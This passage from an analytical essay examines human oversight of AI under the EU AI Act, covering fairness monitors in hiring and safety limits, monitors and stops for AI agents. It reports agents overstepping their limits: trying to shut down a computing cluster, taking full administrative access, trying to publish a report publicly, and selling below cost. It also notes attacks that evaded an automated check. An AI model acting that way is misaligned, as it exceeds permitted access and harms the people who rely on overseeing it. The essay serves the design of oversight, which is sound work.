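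The tolerable rate is harder to define. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise the Act for warning against discrimination without giving any measure of fairness. They cite the 2021 proposal, but the final text doesn't contain a measure of fairness either. An employer that rejects a woman because of her sex cannot defend itself by showing that it rarely does so, whereas the owner of a chemical reactor can plan for one burst in 10,000 years.

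An employer can still set a threshold at which the tool must stop, as long as nobody mistakes it for a permitted amount of discrimination. The best-known threshold is the American 80% rule, under which the selection rate for one group should be at least 80% of the rate for another. Kaya and Bogers warn that this is only a rule of thumb and may not suit the EU. In their own results, the ratio was 0.71 for the AI's recommendations, which would have failed the rule, and 0.85 for the recruiters' choices, which would have passed.

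In the safe state, no rejections would go out and every application would stay open. This is easier in hiring than in lending, because a trainee post can often stay vacant for another month, while a family buying a house may need its loan this week. Handing all applications to recruiters is not automatically safe, since the professionals in the European experiment had biases of their own.

The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues includes questions about whether an alert automatically freezes new decisions until a person reviews them, and about what happens to earlier cases after a malfunction halts the tool. Reopening a job application may come too late if someone else already has the job.

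### What a monitor catches

Suppose a large employer receives 1,000 applications a month, half from women and half from men, and the tool normally passes 20% of each group to the recruiters. A separate program compares the two rates at the end of each month. It halts the tool if the women's rate is below 80% of the men's. A few possible months could look like this:

| Event | Women passed | Men passed | Ratio | Tool halts? |
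|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | No |
| An update lowers the women's pass rate to 14% | 70 | 100 | 0.70 | Yes |
| The tool misreads one qualified woman's CV | 99 | 100 | 0.99 | No |
| The pass rate of the 50 women over 50 falls from 20% to 4% | 92 | 100 | 0.92 | No |
| The tool passes 30 weaker women instead of 30 stronger ones | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | No |

The monitor is useful against the faulty update because a recruiter who sees 40 names at a time would hardly notice that women's chances had fallen from 20% to 14%. The numbers in the table are averages and actual months vary, so the monitor would detect the fault in the first month about 83% of the time. When everything is normal, it would halt the tool by mistake about one month in 25.

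This function fails on about 17% of demands, which is too often for even the lowest safety integrity level in functional safety, where the limit is 10%. It would miss the fault two months in a row only about 3% of the time, but by then around 60 women would have lost their place.

The employer can prevent much of this harm by holding all rejections until the month's figures have passed the check. The monitor then works more like a guard that stops a machine before it reaches someone's hand, but every applicant waits up to a month for an answer.

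A smaller employer would get false alarms more often. If 50 women and 50 men applied each month, the ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance in more than a quarter of normal months, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. The employer could wait for 1,000 applications before checking, but that would take ten months.

The monitor also needs data on which group each applicant belongs to. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. To measure fairness, Kaya and Bogers had to infer the missing data from first names, which worked for about 95% of people. First names are a much less reliable guide to ethnic origin or disability.

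### What a monitor misses

Wrongly rejecting one woman changes the ratio from 1.00 to 0.99. Any threshold low enough to detect that change would halt the tool almost every month. The mistake is just as serious for her as it would be if 30 others had also been wrongly rejected.

The monitor also misses the sharp fall for women over 50, because they make up only a tenth of the women. The employer could monitor them separately, but only ten of them normally pass in a month, so chance would cause many false alarms, and monitoring each additional group would add more.

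Errors that cancel out do not show up in the totals either. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared two ways of screening 600 constructed pairs of a CV and a job with the same language models. In one, the model judged the CV in a single step, and in the other, two AI agents took part in the screening. With Claude Opus 4.7, the two methods passed similar shares of applications, 34.0% and 35.5%, but different ones. A company that switched methods could change who gets an interview without triggering any alarm.

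In lending, later results do not reveal these mistakes, because a bank learns which borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Even when an alarm is correct, someone has to interpret it. The women's pass rate might fall because of a faulty update, or because an advertising campaign brought in many women without the required qualification. Teodorescu and colleagues list a measure that distinguishes these cases by comparing pass rates among qualified applicants only. To use it, someone has to decide who was qualified, which means reading rejected applications.

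## AI agents that act too often for a person to approve each step

A recruiter with 400 job applications could read them all if her employer gave her the time, but an AI agent can take thousands of actions in a day, too many for a person to approve each one. Each action may also depend on the one before. ETSI had such agents in mind when it suggested functional safety and "reasonable oversight" in place of a human in the loop.

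Suppose a home insurer uses an agent to settle claims for burst pipes and broken windows. The agent reads the customer's report, looks at the photos, checks the policy, asks for a plumber's invoice if one is missing, works out the amount and then pays or refuses. At 500 claims a day and about 20 actions per claim, it takes about 10,000 actions a day. A second agent maintains an online shop's servers: it installs updates, restarts crashed machines and deletes data that is no longer needed.

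### When an agent is high-risk

Neither agent is high-risk merely because it acts by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but only some are high-risk. An agent's risk class depends mainly on what its provider intends it to do.

For private insurance, point 5(c) of the Act's list covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, so it doesn't cover settling a claim for a burst pipe. If a health insurer's agent also used people's claims to set their next premium, it would be high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which sorts agents into nine categories by what they do, treats a customer service agent as high-risk once it is part of credit or insurance decisions. That seems too broad for insurance.

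The same paper lists no high-risk trigger for agents that write code or run servers. But point 2 of the Act's list covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Restarting the shop's servers is not a safety task of that kind, even if the shop loses money when a restart goes wrong.

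So Article 14 would not apply to either agent as described, though the GDPR may still restrict automatic refusals of claims. Both are still useful examples because a high-risk agent raises the same practical difficulties.

### Twenty-eight hours of attention

If someone had to approve each of the claims agent's 10,000 daily actions, at ten seconds each, the work would take about 28 hours a day. Four people could share it, so cost alone doesn't rule it out, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the proposed action. At one minute per action, approvals would take 167 hours a day, or 20 minutes per claim. A clerk could probably settle a simple claim by hand in that time.

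A single action also reveals little, and more staff would not solve that problem. "Open photo 3" is harmless, and "pay €840" may be right or wrong depending on the 19 steps before it. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, makes a related point in *The Future of Agentic AI*. If an agent compares offers, accepts the terms and pays almost at once, its user may find it hard to follow what happened.

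### How people supervise agents now

The most detailed public figures come from the AI company Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer, and originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave newer figures. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised on the websites jc-aiwiki and Cosmic, covers October 2025 to January 2026.

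| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported March 2026 | Permission requests that users approved | 93% |
| Reported August 2026 | Permission requests that users approved | 97% |
| Reported August 2026 | Plans that users rejected when the agent presented one | 39% |
| October 2025 to January 2026 | Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
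| October 2025 to January 2026 | How often users interrupted the agent | 5% for users with about 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users |
| June 2026 | Active command-line users who had written a rule to let some commands run without asking | 49.5% |

As people gain experience, many move from being in the loop to being on the loop, where they approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. This may be better supervision, though the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four agents running in parallel and checks on them when necessary. But when an agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes through each review himself.

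Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that evaluates each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed (5%). If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The same commands seem to have been hard for both to catch, so having a person review what the check let through added very little.

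These results have limits. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. The August article also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. In March, however, Anthropic reported that the check wrongly blocked only about 0.4% of actions in real use. The company published the experiment to justify making automatic checking the default.

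Its data from real use also favour the automated check, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

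Such figures would be more convincing if outsiders could examine them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish data on how well they oversee their own agents. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators check its data.

### Does Article 14 fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. In their view, lawmakers assumed that an AI system is a fixed product, that its effects pass through a human user, and that its risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent acts without a user in between and adapts its plans as it works, which makes the control that the rules assume hard to establish.

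The point about human users is less serious for Article 14 than it sounds, because the article already covers systems that act by themselves. The point about fixed products is harder to answer, because a provider has to enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do. This is feasible for a claims agent with six tools, but much harder for a general agent that the deployer can connect to any program in the company.

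*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider's first task is to list everything the agent can do to the outside world, along with the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider can then match the oversight to the action. For the claims agent, a log may be enough for reading a policy and a spending limit for paying €300, but refusing a claim may need a person's decision.

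Having a person approve only the irreversible actions could greatly reduce the workload. According to Cosmic, Anthropic's earlier study classed only 0.8% of its agents' actions as irreversible. For the claims agent, that would be 80 actions a day, which a person could review in under seven hours at five minutes each. But an insurer can't choose the actions by irreversibility alone, because even if it reverses a wrongful refusal a month later, the family may have spent that month without running water.

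Grading actions one by one can also miss harm caused by a combination of actions. For example, the agent may be allowed to read a medical invoice and to write to the policyholder. If the invoice is for the policyholder's adult daughter, a letter that mentions her diagnosis reveals it to her parent, even though each step was permitted. Somebody therefore has to review whole cases as well as individual actions.

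The two papers disagree less about the agents that are hardest to oversee. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways that nobody can trace. It also notes that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The paper's approach seems right for agents with a short and stable list of actions, and Article 14(3) leaves room for it.

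### Advice from Britain and Brussels

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things that nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC advises companies to work out how much autonomy an agent needs and what could go wrong, and then to give it only the access its task requires.

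According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC distinguishes between agents with a human in the loop, agents with a human on the loop and agents that run without human review, and it doesn't ask for human approval of every action. The choice should depend on what could happen if the agent behaves unexpectedly. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants human oversight, technically enforced limits, named people responsible for the agent, and real-time monitoring. It also suggests running agents during office hours at first and extending this to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

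The NCSC's guidance from May was more cautious about where to use agents at all. The agency expects benefits particularly where tasks are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The same month, cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including Britain and the United States, jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which recommends considering simpler solutions, such as dropping a low-value process. Where companies do use agents, the agencies want them to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" before efficiency, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

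The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers published a joint statement on 16 November 2026, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). They argue that low-risk uses may advance faster, but that companies should test, supervise and safeguard an AI system more thoroughly if its use is "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse". They also call for "meaningful human oversight" (DG Humana, *When advisers say AI must protect human agency*, 2026).

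Because the advisers' list uses "or", an agent has to meet only one of its conditions to need stronger oversight in their view. The home insurer's agent would qualify because it is highly autonomous, although the Act does not class it as high-risk. The statement is not binding, and its abstract does not specify what makes oversight meaningful. But it would be a reason for the Commission to consider an agent's autonomy and the reversibility of its actions, as well as its purpose, in future guidance.

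### A list of permitted actions

None of this advice gives a method for deciding how reliable an agent's safeguards must be. Functional safety does, and an engineer could apply it to the claims agent step by step. The first step is to define what the agent may do, much as the authorities approve an area for a driverless shuttle. The insurer could set these limits:

- The agent can read policies and claims but cannot change them.
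- It can pay up to €2,000 per claim, and only to the account that the customer registered before making the claim.
- It can write to customers only with fixed letter templates.
- It cannot refuse a claim or pay less than the customer asked for. It passes these cases to a claims handler.

The payment system and the database have to enforce the limits. An instruction to the AI model is not enough, because the model may misread it or lose it during a long task. The NCSC likewise advises companies to combine instructions with technical controls.

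This step partly solves the problem that nobody can list all of an agent's hazards, which seems to rule out functional safety for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small vending business in the company's office. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. No engineer would have listed that announcement as a hazard in advance. But a minimum price would have prevented the sales below cost, whatever caused them, and a fixed budget would have capped the total loss.

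The method works less well when the permitted actions are broad. An agent that can write freely may promise a customer anything, and an agent with a web browser can do much of what a person can do online. Narrow limits also have a drawback. Anthropic describes its isolated environment for Claude Code as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### A separate monitor

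Next, the insurer needs a monitor that checks each payment before it goes out. A simple program with a few rules could confirm that the amount is within the policy's cover, the account is the registered one, and the claim is still unpaid. Like the reactor's shutdown system, the monitor should have its own source of information, so it should read the amount from the payment order and not from the agent's summary.

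Rules can stop some serious mistakes by software agents. Anthropic reports that one of its internal agents tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete jobs that were using hundreds of processors, but an automated check stopped it. A limit of 20 shutdowns an hour would also have stopped nearly all of this, and applying it would not have required any judgment about what the agent was trying to do. In another case, an agent that needed to read billing data chose a role with full administrative control. A fixed list of permitted roles would have prevented that.

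A third case is harder to catch with a rule. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Programmers use such sites every day, and whether an upload is acceptable depends on what is in the file. Similarly, the claims monitor can compare an amount with a policy, but it can't determine whether a photo shows a burst pipe or an old stain. Checking the photo would require another learned model or a person.

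A learned monitor is useful but hard to rely on. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and even the lowest safety integrity level allows no more than 10%. Fixing gaps can also open new ones. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that the check missed, Anthropic gave the check more information about its surroundings. In a second test with new attacks, the updated check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Fixed rules therefore make sense for the worst outcomes, with a learned check for the rest.

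### Limits on what nobody can undo

Some actions become much safer if they take effect later. The shop's agent could move old data to a folder that empties after 30 days, and the insurer could hold payments until the next morning. These delays give staff time to notice mistakes and intervene without having to approve anything, but they don't help if nobody looks during the delay.

A daily limit on total payments reduces the loss from many small errors. Suppose the agent normally makes 400 payments a day averaging €500, or €200,000 in total, and the insurer sets the limit at €250,000. If a fault doubles every payment, the agent reaches the limit after 250 payments and has overpaid €125,000. Without the limit, it would have overpaid €200,000. The insurer could reduce the loss further by lowering the limit, but then the agent would stop on ordinary busy days.

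Such limits can't cover everything. An agent can't take back confidential information it has sent to the wrong person, and holding every message until the next morning would make a customer service agent useless.

### Stopping halfway

If the monitor finds a serious fault, the agent should move to a safe state. For the claims agent, this could mean making no more payments and leaving all files open. The delay is harmless for a broken window, but a family whose house has flooded may need money for a hotel that night. The insurer would therefore have to keep enough staff to handle urgent claims by hand.

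The shop's agent has a different problem, because stopping partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose it is installing an update on 200 servers and stops after 90. If the old and new versions store orders in different formats, some customers' orders may disappear. The safe state is for all servers to run the same version, so the agent has to finish the update or undo it before it stops. Databases have long been able to make a group of changes take effect together or not at all, but this doesn't cover actions outside the database, such as sending an email.

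The NCSC wants companies to always be able to halt an agent immediately. According to Turner, this may require stopping the program and cutting its access to the network and the AI model. An immediate halt can conflict with Article 14, which requires a high-risk system to stop in a safe state. Machine builders face the same conflict and often provide two kinds of stop, an immediate one that cuts the power and a controlled one that first brings the machine to rest. An agent also needs both. Its supervisor would normally use the controlled stop, and use the immediate one when continuing for even a minute would be worse than leaving a task unfinished.

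### Failures per hour

The reactor's shutdown system had to act once every two years, but an agent's monitor may have to act several times a day. Engineers would therefore count the monitor's dangerous failures per hour.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the claims agent's actions, or ten a day, is a mistake that the monitor must stop. If the monitor misses one in 2,000, its probability of failure of 0.0005 would count as SIL 3 for a function that faces no more than one demand a year. But with ten demands a day, it lets a mistake through every 200 days, or about 0.0002 times an hour. Even SIL 1 allows fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, which is one in about 11 years. To reach that level, the monitor could miss no more than about one mistake in 42,000.

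This may not matter much to the insurer, because one wrong payment of up to €2,000 every 200 days is a tolerable loss and safety integrity levels are meant for hazards such as injuries. The same miss rate would be unacceptable for an agent whose mistakes could hurt someone. The provider of such an agent can also reduce the number of demands, for example by removing a tool that the agent often misuses.

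The calculation leaves out systematic faults. If nobody wrote a rule against paying a customer twice under two claim numbers, the monitor will miss every such payment. So the insurer also needs people to check a sample of the payments that the monitor let through.

### When to ask a person

The last step is to bring in a person when the agent reaches its limits, as the German shuttle does. Suppose 100 of the 500 claims a day exceed €2,000 or might end in a full or partial refusal. At ten minutes each, claims handlers would need about 17 hours a day in total to review them. That is less than the 28 hours needed to approve every action at ten seconds each, and the handlers would spend it on cases that need judgement.

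A flood, like the storm in the shuttle example, would bring far more cases at once, many of them urgent.

Claude Code has a simple form of escalation. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the user has to approve its actions again. Users get fewer requests this way, so they may pay more attention to each. But in Anthropic's experiment, even testers at the start of a session caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. A user who suddenly has to approve commands in the middle of a long task may do no better.

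Asking people to approve a plan would probably be more useful than asking them to approve single commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they evidently read many of them. Some will have rejected a plan because they wanted something else, not because it was dangerous. Still, a claims handler can judge a plan such as "refuse the claim because the pipe had been leaking for months" much better than the twentieth command in a list.

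The agent also has to recognise when to ask a person. A fixed rule, such as the €2,000 limit, triggers reliably. If the agent instead relies on its own confidence to decide when to ask, it may misunderstand a claim and settle it without asking anyone. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Which agents could run this way today

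ETSI's suggestion fits an agent best if its provider can list the permitted actions, a simple rule can detect the worst outcomes, and the agent can pause long enough for a person to respond. Some typical cases look like this:

| Agent | Can the provider list its actions? | Can a rule detect the worst outcomes? | Can it pause safely? | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays small home insurance claims | Yes | Mostly | Yes, except for urgent claims | No |
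| Restarts servers and installs updates | Yes | Mostly | Usually, after finishing or undoing a step | Usually not |
| Adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes | Yes | Yes, for excessive doses | Only by switching to a fixed dose | Generally yes, as part of a regulated medical device |
| Screens job applicants | Yes | No | Usually | Yes |
| Runs errands through a browser and email | No | No | Often | Usually not |

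The first two agents could run under this kind of supervision now. They don't need ETSI's suggestion to comply with Article 14, because the article generally does not apply to them. Article 14 does apply to the agent that screens applicants, but functional safety offers little protection against unfair rejections. An agent that runs errands can do too many different things for anyone to set tight limits on it.

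The insulin pump is the best match for these agents. If it acts every five minutes, it makes 288 adjustments a day, too many for a person to approve. A separate, simple program can cap the dose, and the pump can fall back on a fixed background dose and alert the patient. Stopping the insulin altogether can become dangerous within hours, so it is not a safe state. Article 14 still requires a person who can understand, override and stop the pump.

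In critical infrastructure, an agent that runs the pumps at a waterworks is high-risk under the Act's list only if it is a safety component, meaning the AI itself is part of the protection. ISO and IEC offer the least help for that arrangement when the AI is a deep neural network. If an ordinary pressure valve provides the protection and the agent only controls the pumps, functional safety works much better, but Article 14 may no longer apply.
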